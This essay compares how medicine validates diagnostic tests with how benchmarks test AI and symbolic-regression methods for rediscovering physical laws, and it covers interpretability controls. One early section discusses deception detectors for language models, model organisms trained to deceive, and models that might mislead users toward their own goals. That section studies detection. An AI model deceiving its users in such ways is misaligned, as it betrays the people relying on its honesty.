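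The paper proposes two measures of how natural an organism is. In the first, the organism and the original model work through the same arithmetic problems, and a classifier tries to tell from the written reasoning which model produced it. If the classifier is right only 50% of the time, it can't tell them apart. The second measure turns the difference between the two models' activations into words, and a language model judges what share of those words relate to the property that the researchers planted, ideally 0%.

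Both measures assume that a realistic organism should resemble the original model overall. This seems reasonable for a narrow hidden property, but a natural case could also have traces, and organisms with a perfect score would then make the test slightly too hard. The measures still let researchers grade planted cases by difficulty. A given detection rate is weaker evidence for a method if a classifier can spot the organisms 95% of the time than if it can spot them 55% of the time.

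### Random networks as healthy controls

The planted cases measure whether a method finds something that is there. To measure how often it produces false positives, researchers also need networks with nothing to find, which they can easily make by assigning random weights and skipping training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders. A language model internally represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, one feature is active only when the text is about, say, legal contracts, and another only when it is in French.

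There are too many features for people to inspect, so researchers have automated the work. A language model writes a description of a feature based on pieces of text that activate it. Then a model uses the description to predict which other pieces of text will activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable. Researchers have often taken a high average score across features as evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the network uses.

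If high interpretability scores showed that a network had learned concepts, a network with random weights should score much lower, because it has learned none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that it does not. In diagnostic terms, the metrics have poor specificity for learned concepts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the features from a trained network pass the test for interpretability, and 75% of the features from a random network also pass. The likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 75, or about 1.07, so passing the test barely changes the odds that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

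Random networks can produce interpretable features because their input is still real text. Different words lead to different internal numbers even if the weights are random, so an autoencoder may find a feature that is active whenever the word "dog" appears. The description "dog" is then correct, but it describes the text, not what training did to the network. The usual scores don't distinguish features like this from features of trained networks, although this doesn't show that the trained networks' features are meaningless.

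A random network is also an easy control, like a healthy volunteer in a study of a diagnostic test, because it has no learned structure that could resemble the concepts a researcher is looking for. The metrics did poorly even on this control, so there is little reason to expect them to do well on harder ones, such as a network that learned simple word patterns but not those concepts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites other disappointing results from 2024, in which features failed to transfer to different kinds of data or to give reliable control over a model's behaviour. These results fit the comparison with individual neurons in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. All of these tests check whether a feature has the effects it should have, which is stricter than checking whether its description makes sense.

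### Deception without a reference standard

Some researchers hope to detect when a language model is lying from its internal activations. They can train a probe like the one Liu and colleagues used for force, but one that predicts a label, deceptive or honest, instead of a number. Training it requires examples of both, and the simplest way to get deceptive ones is to instruct a model to lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on plain, instructed falsehoods and then tested them on less clear-cut cases.

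An instructed lie is easy to label because the researcher asked for it. But people worry about models that might mislead their users to achieve their own goals, without being told to lie and perhaps without saying anything false. A probe trained on instructed lies might respond to deception, but it might also respond to the instruction, to role-playing, or to the falsehood of the statement.

Testing the probe on harder cases should settle this, but the labels for those cases are less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They support this with conceptual arguments, a review of existing experiments and their own case studies. A false answer isn't enough to label a model deceptive, because the model may have made a mistake. No examination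 can confirm a model's intentions the way a pathologist can confirm appendicitis by examining the appendix.

Uncertain labels can favour the wrong detector. Suppose researchers label 100 answers as deceptive because they are false, but in 20 of them the model was only mistaken. A perfect detector of deception would flag only the other 80, so its measured sensitivity would be 80%, while a detector that flags every false statement would score 100%.

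The researchers could avoid the problem by keeping only the answers they are sure about. But if those were 60 instructed lies, both detectors would flag all 60, and the test could no longer tell the detectors apart. The tongue swab for tuberculosis likewise looked better when the reference test missed the hard cases. How easy a case is to label and how easy it is to detect are even more closely linked for deception, because an answer is easy to label for much the same reasons that it is an obvious case.

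Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds, which they consider valuable but probably insufficient alone. For example, researchers can train a model organism to deceive, which makes the labels more certain. But a probe could then succeed by detecting traces of that training, and nobody has a large enough set of natural cases with sufficiently certain labels to rule this out.

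## What did medicine change in the way it validates tests?

Medical researchers now have a widely accepted design for a fair study of a diagnostic test, checklists for reporting and judging such studies, and a way to correct for some unrepresentative samples. They recommend this design more often than they use it, and many studies of AI diagnosis still compare people already known to have a disease with people known not to have it.

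### A study of suspected blood clots

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) uses data from a study that followed most of the recipe. The study enrolled 1,295 consecutive patients who went to their family doctor with a painful and swollen or red leg, a possible sign of a clot in a deep vein. Every patient had a D-dimer test, which measures a substance that clots release as they break down, and then an ultrasound scan as the reference standard. Anyone with a normal scan had another a week later. The people doing the scans did not know the D-dimer results. The scans found clots in 289 patients (22%). The D-dimer test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 38%.

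Doctors had suspected a clot in the leg of each of the 1,006 patients without one, which probably lowered the specificity. Consecutive enrolment automatically includes such patients and, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, stops researchers from choosing whom to include.

Researchers can still leave out the look-alikes during the analysis. The UCSF chapter describes a study of whether a missing nasal bone on an ultrasound scan at 13 weeks of pregnancy is a sign of Down syndrome. Among fetuses with normal chromosomes, 129 of 5,223 lacked the bone, a specificity of 97.5%. The researchers had left out 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, 95 of which also lacked it. Counting them as fetuses without Down syndrome lowers the specificity to 95.9% and the share of positive results that were correct from 64% to 51%.

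Giving everyone the same reference standard prevents another error. In a study of children who might have intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, every child with a positive ultrasound scan had a contrast enema, an X-ray examination that shows the bowel. Doctors only observed most of the children with a negative scan. The scan's sensitivity was 93% (37 of 40). But intussusception can resolve without treatment, and a child who recovered that way under observation would have counted as healthy. The UCSF chapter calculates that if about 10% of the 86 observed children had recovered this way, enemas would have revealed nine more cases that the scan had missed, and the sensitivity would have been 76%.

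Blinding addresses the lack of independence that Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. In a bladder tumour study that the radiology review praises, two radiologists looked for tumours on CT scans before anyone had examined the patients' bladders with a camera. The review also recommends fixing the cut-off for a positive result in advance, because researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick one that happens to suit their sample.

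These measures don't make one accuracy figure valid everywhere. According to the UCSF chapter, pale skin is probably a more sensitive sign of iron deficiency anaemia in Tanzania than in the United States, because the deficiency is likely to be more severe there. It may also be less specific, since malaria and HIV can make children anaemic too. Rutjes and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider spectrum effects in every design, including single-gate studies. If studies report results by severity and by patients' other illnesses, doctors can use the figures for patients like their own.

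### Reweighting a selected sample

When researchers can't test everyone but know each person's chance of being selected, they can weight each person they test by one divided by that chance. Someone with a 25% chance gets a weight of 4 and so represents four people in the population.

Biesheuvel and colleagues tried this on the clot data. They kept all 289 patients with a clot, drew 289 at random from the 1,006 without one, and repeated the draw 100 times. The D-dimer test was positive in 271 of the patients with a clot and, on average, in 178 of the selected patients without one. Without weighting, these numbers give a positive predictive value of 271 ÷ 449, or 60%. But each patient without a clot had only a 28.7% chance of being selected, so each selected one must be counted 3.48 times. The 178 false positives then represent about 620, and the predictive value becomes 271 ÷ 891, or 30%,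 the same as in the full study.

The correction works because the researchers knew they were sampling from 1,006 patients. In an ordinary two-gate study, nobody knows how many people the controls represent, so nobody can calculate the weights. Rutjes and colleagues had already proposed the kind of sampling that Biesheuvel and colleagues tested, calling it a "two-gate design with representative sampling". Sampling cases and controls separately is therefore not a flaw in itself, provided both come from the same group of suspected patients.

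Weights can also correct the mix of mild and severe cases. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people with a disease, in the same proportions as the invented clinic described earlier, and a study is much more likely to recruit the severe cases.

| Severity | Cases in the clinic | Cases in the study | Weight | Cases the test detects | Detected cases × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 150 | 120 | 1.25 | 118 | 147.5 |
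| Moderate | 350 | 70 | 5 | 56 | 280 |
| Mild | 500 | 20 | 25 | 9 | 225 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **210** | | **183** | **652.5** |

The study's unweighted sensitivity is 183 ÷ 210, or 87%. The weighted figure is 652.5 ÷ 1,000, or 65%, which is correct for the clinic. But this estimate depends heavily on the 20 mild cases. If the test had detected one more of them, the estimate would have risen to 68%.

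With a few strata, this is the same calculation as the weighted average for sensitivity, and it likewise can't cover strata that the study left out. Weights are more useful when selection depends on many characteristics at once, and researchers can estimate the weights if they are unknown. In *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, the researchers wanted to know how well their models would do on all the hospital admissions where doctors might use them, but some admissions had no correct answer to score against. They trained another model to predict, from the patient's records, whether the answer would be available, and weighted the scored admissions by the inverse of that probability. The resulting estimate can be wrong if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

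Researchers use similar weights when only some patients have had the reference standard. The UCSF chapter gives the example of newborns with jaundice, whose skin turns yellow from the head downwards. A study checked how far down the yellowing reached against a blood test, but included only babies who were going to have the blood test anyway. Yellowing below the nipples had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 19% for a high bilirubin level. Babies with little yellowing rarely had the blood test, so the study included too few missed cases and correct negatives.

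The researchers could have counted each tested baby twice if a random half of the mildly yellow babies had had the test, but doctors don't choose babies at random. They may test a baby who is only slightly yellow because its mother's antibodies are destroying its red blood cells, which makes a high bilirubin level more likely. Counting these babies twice would exaggerate the number of cases that the yellowing misses. Weights based only on the result of the test under study can't correct for a reason for testing that the researchers haven't recorded.

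### One question at a time

In *The Architecture of Diagnostic Research*, Sackett and Haynes sort the questions about a new test into four phases:

- Phase I asks whether people with the disease have different results from normal people.
- Phase II asks whether people with certain results are more likely to have the disease than people with other results.
- Phase III asks whether the test separates people with and without the disease among patients "in whom it is clinically sensible to suspect" it.
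- Phase IV asks whether patients who have the test end up in better health than similar patients who don't.

Researchers can answer the phase I and II questions with known patients and healthy controls. The first CEA results came from people with established cancers and people without cancer. They were an encouraging answer to the phase I question, but many readers took them as an answer to the phase III question.

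Rutjes and colleagues likewise accept two-gate studies for early investigation. They say a case-control study used for an overall evaluation should closely mimic a cross-sectional one.

Starting with easy cases saves money, but it misleads people unless someone carries out the later phases. More than two thirds of the studies of blood tests for endometrial cancer were two-gate studies. Some of those markers may have been rightly dropped, but the promising ones still need testing on women with bleeding after the menopause.

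An accurate test does not always improve patients' health, so the ideal evaluation, according to the UCSF chapter, is a trial that randomly assigns patients to have the test or not. Such trials are rare outside screening. One screening example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* downgrades the certainty of MASAI's evidence to moderate because the trial covers one AI system in one screening programme. It rates the certainty of the pooled sensitivity and specificity of AI in mammography as very low.

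### Checklists for authors and reviewers

STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy, lists what authors should include in a paper. The 2015 version has 30 items and remains the general standard. Among other things, authors should state what the test is for, how they identified potential participants (from symptoms, for example, or from a registry) and how many people dropped out at each stage. Readers can then judge whether the participants resemble the patients in their own clinic. STARD doesn't forbid any design, so a paper that compares very ill patients with healthy students could comply with every item as long as the authors described the comparison.

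*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends STARD to AI by adding or changing 18 items. More than 240 people helped develop it. Sounderajah and colleagues ask authors to describe how they handled their data sets, evaluated the AI system and considered bias and fairness. A 2026 appraisal, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, warns that the longer list may put authors off and that it lacks detailed instructions.

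QUADAS-2 (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) is for people who review existing studies. It covers patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", which includes whether all patients had the same reference standard. Its questions include "Was a consecutive or random sample of patients enrolled?" and "Was a case–control design avoided?"

Reviewers judge a study's risk of bias separately from its applicability. Risk of bias is the risk that the study's design distorted its figures. Applicability is whether the patients, the test and the disease match the reviewer's question. The clot study would do well on risk of bias for the way it chose its patients. But a reviewer interested in hospital patients who have just had surgery would have doubts about its applicability, since it covered patients visiting family doctors.

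Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (2022), a draft chapter of a handbook for reviewers, recommends QUADAS-2. QUADAS-3 replaced that version in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using the new version first describe the ideal trial for their question, then compare each study with it. They rate each accuracy figure separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This would matter for the coronavirus antibody study, where one rating could not have suited both the figures that included the intermediate cases and those that left them out.

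### Have researchers followed the advice?

Reporting has improved slowly and is still incomplete. The table shows how many STARD items authors reported in four groups of papers. The counts are only roughly comparable, because the reviewers scored the items differently.

| Papers | Items reported, on average |
|---|---|
| 66 studies published in 2015 or 2019 | 18.5 of 29 |
| Studies in the journal *European Radiology*, 2015 and 2019 | 15.9 of 29 |
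| 74 studies of bedside ultrasound in acute care | 19.7 of 30 |
| 106 studies of questionnaires for depression | 11.5 of 34 |

The first row comes from *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019, a modest gain for a compulsory checklist. The second row comes from *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* In that journal, the share of papers with a participant flow diagram rose from 21% to 50%. Authors described the test under study better than they described the reference standard.

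*Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines in Acute Point-of-Care Ultrasound Research* covers 74 papers, only five of which mentioned following STARD. The low figure for depression, from *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies*, leaves out items that authors reported only in part, about nine per paper.

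These surveys measure what authors reported. An author can describe a two-gate study more clearly without recruiting more representative patients, so the surveys can't show whether published accuracy figures have moved closer to how tests perform in practice.

Reviews that use QUADAS-2 give more detail about study design, and their results for AI are discouraging. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), the reviewers rated 63 of 94 AI studies as having a high risk of bias in how they selected patients, and the other 31 as unclear. The main reason was that researchers had used existing public image collections. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) rates 18 of 29 studies as high or unclear risk on patient selection, partly because of case-control designs. In the mammography review, patient selection was again the weakest area, and researchers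 had often added extra cancer cases to their samples.

The use of case-control designs varies between fields. Only four of the 21 studies of the neck spine in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Cervical Degenerative Diseases* (2026) had one. A high risk-of-bias rating doesn't show how large the error is, and an "unclear" rating may mean only that the authors left something out.

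The review *Application of artificial intelligence in the assessment of thyroid eye disease (TED)* sets aside the question about case-control designs as redundant for machine learning. Its reviewers may have been thinking of training, for which researchers need many examples with and without the disease and can collect them separately. But a trained program's measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test set, just as a blood test's does.

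### What the remedies cost

Single-gate studies of rare diseases have to be very large. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, a study needs roughly 100 people with the disease. If 22% of suspected patients have it, as in the clot study, a single-gate study would have to enrol about 450 people. If one in 1,000 has it, the study would have to enrol 100,000, whereas a two-gate study could recruit 100 patients from specialist clinics. Holtman, Berger and colleagues collected designs for this problem in *Development of practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low-prevalence situations*. The sampling that Biesheuvel and colleagues tested reduces the number of people who need the new test, but everyone still needs the reference standard.

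The reference standard is often more expensive than the test, and it can be invasive. Follow-up is less invasive but takes time. The radiology review describes a survey of studies on MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity. One likely reason is that some patients with positive scans had not yet developed the disease when the study ended, so their results counted as false positives.

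Some diseases have no single error-free test, and a larger budget doesn't help much with that. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) surveyed studies in which a group of experts made the diagnosis instead, in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Experts are most likely to disagree about mild or unusual cases. If researchers leave out the patients the experts disagree about, a study can lose the hard cases even if it enrolled every suspected patient.

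Researchers who keep ambiguous patients in a study have to decide which of them count as having the disease. One study of a test for narrowed leg arteries tried several definitions on the same patients. When arteries counted as diseased from 50% narrowing, the test's sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 83%. With a 70% threshold, sensitivity was 86% and specificity 76%. Where no definition is clearly right, the UCSF chapter suggests starting from the decision the test should inform and looking for results that predict how patients will respond to treatment.

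## How would a rediscovery test with a realistic case mix be built and reported?

The designers would first describe the data the method will be used on, just as a good diagnostic study starts with the patients doctors will suspect of having the disease. That description determines which problems belong in the test and how to average the results.

A hypothetical laboratory studies friction in machine parts. Its tables have 50 to 500 measurements and up to eight columns. Measurement errors are about 5%, and most quantities vary by less than a factor of ten. The staff want a method that reports a formula when there is one to find, and they will check each reported formula with a two-week experiment.

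Many published recovery rates don't apply to this laboratory. Udrescu and Tegmark's, for example, came from 100,000 noiseless rows per law. Rates from tests in which a language model designs its own experiments don't apply either, because the laboratory's tables already exist. When Wiemann and colleagues placed the test particles in their simulated worlds at random instead of letting the model choose, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both did worse.

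The field of science matters too. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by Thing and Koksbang with 28 data sets from cosmology and astroparticle physics, on which most of the 12 methods tested did poorly. Thing and Koksbang argue that standard collections are sensible for academic comparisons but don't represent the problems of a particular field.

The laboratory can describe its data by listing the last 40 data sets in its records, in order, including those that produced no useful result. Memory is less reliable because people tend to remember the data that gave a clean result.

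### Choosing the strata

The table lists features that can make a law harder to find, with the friction law F = μN as the example.

| Feature | Convenient version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | 5% error, larger for small forces |
| Range covered | Each variable varies by a factor of 100 | Each varies by a factor of 3 |
| Irrelevant variables | None | Contact area, which is larger for heavier blocks |
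| Missing variables | None | Nobody recorded the temperature, which changes μ |
| Length of the law | One multiplication | Ten operations |
| Familiarity | In every textbook | Altered, or published last month |

Six features produce too many combinations to fill with cases, so the designers could define strata by two of them, such as noise and length, and let the others vary at random in the proportions that the laboratory's records suggest. If the method uses a language model, the designers should also stratify by familiarity, which they can measure with Huang and colleagues' recall test.

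The same setting, such as a given noise level, can be easy in one problem and hard in another. Wiemann and colleagues added increasing noise to two of their worlds, one with 2 particles and one with 26. In the small world, the models' explanations became very poor above 20% noise. In the large one, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50%, partly because it designed experiments that reduced the effect of the noise. A stratum called "20% noise" would therefore mix easy and hard cases unless it was also defined by how much data the method receives.

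The position of the sampling range also matters, as well as its width. Kahlmeyer and colleagues sampled exp(x) − x³ at 100 evenly spaced points on an interval of length 10, then shifted the interval along the axis. The recovery rates of two search programs changed with the interval's position.

Designers should choose the problems for each stratum before any method has attempted them. For a part of SRBench that measures only prediction, Aldeia and colleagues removed data sets that every earlier program, or a simple linear regression, had fitted almost perfectly. This helps separate good programs from better ones, but it makes the collection harder than the original. If designers remove problems, they can report how many and why, as authors following STARD should for excluded patients.

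### Controls and near-misses

The simplest control is a real table with its output column shuffled, so that each force is paired with another block's measurements and any remaining relation is due to chance. Shuffled tables are easy controls, so a method that passes on them may still fail on look-alikes.

Deleting a necessary column makes a harder control. If someone measures weights on the Earth, the Moon and Mars but doesn't record g, no formula in m alone gives the force. A method might still report F = 9.8m if most rows come from Earth. Designers can adjust the difficulty by changing the fraction of rows that come from Earth.

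Real data sets without a known law could serve as look-alikes. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes choosing eight real data sets from a public collection and leaving out data on highly subjective or random processes, such as human decisions in games, because they were unlikely to yield universal laws. A test for false laws could use the excluded data sets. Nobody can prove that they contain no law, so the designers would have to label them "probably no law" and report them separately.

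In a near-miss, a law exists but a wrong formula fits almost as well. The 2025 version of SRBench has an example with Kepler's data on the six planets known in his time. Under his third law, the length of a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun to the power 1.5. Of the best formulas the programs found, the closest to this law was 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled distance. It had an R² of 1.00. But tanh levels off, so the formula predicts that no planet takes more than about 40 years to orbit the Sun, whereas Uranus takes 84.

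Other cases come from history. The Titius–Bode rule uses a planet's place in the sequence to give its distance from the Sun. It fitted the planets known in the eighteenth century but puts Neptune almost 30% too far out.

Building a control takes as much care as building a case. Ray reported no false laws on five control systems, but at least two of them have a conserved quantity. Two others are equations for a wave on a closed loop, in which the wave's average height never changes. Ray mentions this for one of them and calls the quantity trivial, which is reasonable because all his waves have an average height of zero. That leaves only the Lorenz system as a control that doesn't depend on a definition of "trivial".

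Even five sound controls would give only a rough estimate of a method's false-law rate. If the method reports no false laws on any of the five, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0 to 52%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 controls with no false laws.

### Letting the method report nothing

Controls with no law to find are useful only if the method can decline to answer. In Huang and colleagues' test, the software accepts only a formula on the last turn of each attempt, and a missing answer scores 0, the same as a useless one. This is reasonable when every problem has a law, but it means guessing can never lower a model's score.

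A simple scoring rule changes this. Suppose a correct law earns 1 point, no formula earns 0, and a wrong formula costs c points. A method whose formula is correct with probability p can expect p − c(1 − p) points for reporting it. Reporting therefore pays only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If there is no penalty for wrong formulas (c = 0), the method should always report one. If c is 1, it should report a formula only when it is more likely right than wrong. A laboratory can set c by deciding how many wasted experiments it would accept to find one true law. If it would accept three, c is 1/3, and it should follow up any formula with more than a 25% chance of being correct.

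A wrong law or a blank will do more harm in some laboratories than in others, so designers should publish the number of correct laws, wrong laws and blanks as well as the points. They could also publish these numbers for several cut-offs, as long as they name the cut-off for the headline result beforehand.

### Fixing the scoring in advance

The most important rule defines what counts as the same law. Algebra software sometimes fails to recognise that two formulas are equal, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues also compared them numerically at 1,000 random points, and both checks gave the same recovery rates. Other cases need a decision. For Hubble's data on galaxy distances and speeds, the closest formula in the 2025 SRBench was D + 0.090, in rescaled units. Like Hubble's law, this is a straight line in the distance D, but Aldeia and colleagues do not count it as a recovery.

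Ray's test shows what can happen when scoring ignores the form of the law. His program's best expression for a mass on a spring was a combination of trigonometric functions, not the energy. For two masses joined by springs to each other and to fixed points, one accepted expression he gives is a logarithmic function of the sum of their momenta, although the outer springs keep changing that sum. Both count as discoveries because they varied little on the test data. The program's four successes out of four are therefore not a 100% recovery rate.

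Partial credit can also mislead. Kahlmeyer and colleagues score formulas from 0 to 1 by how many sub-expressions they share with the true law. The neural network program DSR scored 0.28 and ordinary linear regression 0.25, though neither recovered the laws. A straight line does well because it is short and so contains few wrong parts.

The designers also have to decide how many attempts a method gets, and they should score only its final answer. Aldeia and colleagues ran each program 30 times per data set and plotted the best result, which they call an optimistic view. A scientist would have to pick one of the 30 formulas without knowing the answer, which is a skill in itself. Huang and colleagues compared each submitted formula with the best one the model had considered. On a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5, GPT-5.4-mini lost an average of 0.14 by submitting the wrong candidate,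 while GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.03 to 0.04.

Preparing the data can also change the problem. SRBench rescales every column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. F = mg is then no longer a single product, because multiplying out the rescaled columns adds a term in m, a term in g and a constant. A method might find the original formula but miss the longer one. The test's designers can avoid this by giving each method the original numbers and letting it do its own rescaling.

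### Where can realistic cases with known answers come from?

This is the hardest choice in the design, because the more realistic the data are, the less certain anyone can be about the law behind them.

The 2025 SRBench has 12 small data sets for testing whether programs can recover known laws. Seven contain real measurements, including those of Kepler's planets, Hubble's galaxies and Henrietta Leavitt's pulsating stars. The other five come from formulas with 1% to 20% noise. Of the 25 programs that Aldeia and colleagues compared, only one recovered an established equation, and it recovered only Leavitt's relation between a star's brightness and the logarithm of its period, which is a straight line.

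These data contain real noise, so a longer formula can fit them better than the accepted equation, particularly for Hubble's galaxies. Scoring by fit would therefore penalise the true law.

The data sets are also few and famous. A language model has almost certainly read about Kepler's and Hubble's laws. Scientists found several of these laws from the same measurements, so the data were good enough for a person to succeed. Data sets whose laws nobody could find are missing, much as a study of diagnosed patients leaves out people whose disease nobody noticed.

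A simulator can produce any number of problems with a known, unfamiliar law, but Matsubara and colleagues found realistic noise hard to simulate. Wiemann and colleagues list similar limits in their own simulated worlds, which have few particles, simple random noise and no instrument errors.

Huang and colleagues took the noise for their altered laws from real data. They subtracted the formula from the measurements, removed any smooth trend from the differences, and drew the noise for each new measurement from the differences at similar inputs. The noise can therefore be larger in some regions than in others, as it often is in practice. But a smooth trend in the differences is often a sign that the formula lacks something, such as a variable that nobody measured. Removing the trend makes the altered law exactly true in the simulator, which the scoring requires, but it also removes one of the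 main difficulties of real data. They also only ever reduced the noise, so no problem in the simulator is noisier than the original measurements.

Problems built on recent specialist formulas, such as Huang and colleagues' 118 problems, have real data and laws that models often can't recall. But the published formula may be wrong or incomplete, so a method that returns something else may have failed or may have found a better law. Huang and colleagues preferred topics where the published laws could be improved, and they used the formulas as a standard to beat instead of as the correct answer. They also kept a problem only if at least one published formula did better than a naive prediction, which leaves out topics where nobody has made progress.

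No single source is enough, but a laboratory could combine the advantages of two. It could take its own table of loads, speeds and contact areas and replace the measured friction with values calculated from a law of its choosing. The inputs would keep their real gaps and correlations, and repeated measurements of the same block would supply the noise.

Real measurements of known laws could then serve as a check on the artificial problems. If a program recovers most of the artificial laws but hardly any real ones with similar noise and numbers of rows, the artificial problems are probably too easy.

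### Reporting by stratum

Suppose the designers made 100 problems in each of three strata and 100 controls of each of three kinds. Invented results for one method, A, might look like this.

| Problems | Correct law | Wrong law | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Middling | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Hard | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Controls with a shuffled output column | – | 1 | 99 |
| Controls with a necessary column missing | – | 10 | 90 |
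| Look-alikes | – | 40 | 60 |

The separate rows are more useful than any average of them. On hard problems the method is wrong more than twice as often as it is right, so its formulas there need checking. Using only the shuffled controls would have given a false-law rate of 1%, whereas the rate for the look-alikes was 40%.

The average recovery rate depends on the mix of problems. Suppose a method recovers the law in 95% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones. If 80% of the test problems are easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, its average is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 15, or 86%. If 10% are easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, the average is 0.10 × 95 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.60 × 15, or 37%.

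These figures depend on how precisely the recovery rate in each stratum is estimated. A benchmark of 120 problems spread evenly over 20 strata has six in each. If a method solves one of the six, its recovery rate for that stratum is 17%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. If the hard stratum in the example had only these six problems, that interval would put the overall rate between 85% and 88% for a laboratory with 5% hard problems, but between 28% and 66% for one with 60%, so the estimate would be least precise for the laboratories that most need it.

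With 100 problems and 15 successes, the interval for the stratum narrows to about 9% to 24%. Running the method 30 times on the same six problems doesn't narrow it, because that only measures how consistent the method is on those six. If the designers can't make enough problems, they can merge strata or fit a statistical model to all the results together, but such a model usually assumes that noise hinders the rediscovery of short laws as much as long ones.

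### What if the target mix is a guess?

Nobody knows the true mix of easy, medium and hard cases among undiscovered laws, so the designers can report results for several mixes. The table compares method A with a hypothetical method B, which recovers 85% of the easy laws, 65% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones.

| Easy / middling / hard | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 86% | 79% |
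| 50% / 30% / 20% | 69% | 68% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 37% | 46% |

A laboratory that expects mostly easy problems should choose A, and one that expects mostly hard problems should choose B. The choice hardly matters near the middle row. The laboratory only needs to know which side of that row its mix of problems falls on, and its list of 40 past data sets may be enough to show that.

The same approach works for the share of reported laws that are correct. For method A, this share depends on the case mix and on how many data sets have a law. The table assumes equal numbers of the three kinds of control.

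| Data sets with a law | 80% easy, 5% hard | 10% easy, 60% hard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 28% |
| 50% | 79% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 55% |

The range from 28% to 90% is wide, but it may still be enough to decide whether to use the method. The friction laboratory follows up any formula with more than a 25% chance of being correct, and every figure in the table is higher than that, so it would use the method whichever figure is right. A laboratory whose experiments take a year might need a 75% chance, and it would have to find out more about its data before deciding.

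As in medicine, reweighting cannot account for kinds of problem that the test left out, such as finding laws that involve quantities nobody has thought to measure.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

A reader who meets the claim that a method rediscovers known laws can ask:

- **What will people use the method for, and do the test data resemble that use?** The number of rows, the noise and the ranges are usually easy to find in the paper.
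- **Who chose the columns, and do they all belong in the law?**
- **How many data sets had no law, and what kind were they?**
- **Could the method report nothing, and did it lose anything by guessing?**
- **Could the method have known the answer already?** For a language model, the paper should say how often the model gives the formula without data. For other programs, the reader can check whether the researchers chose the building blocks or cut-offs after seeing the same problems.
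- **What counted as a success: a close fit, a similar formula or the exact law, and in how many attempts?**
- **Are there results for each kind of problem, and how many problems does each rest on?**
- **Which problems did the researchers leave out, and had they already seen the results?**
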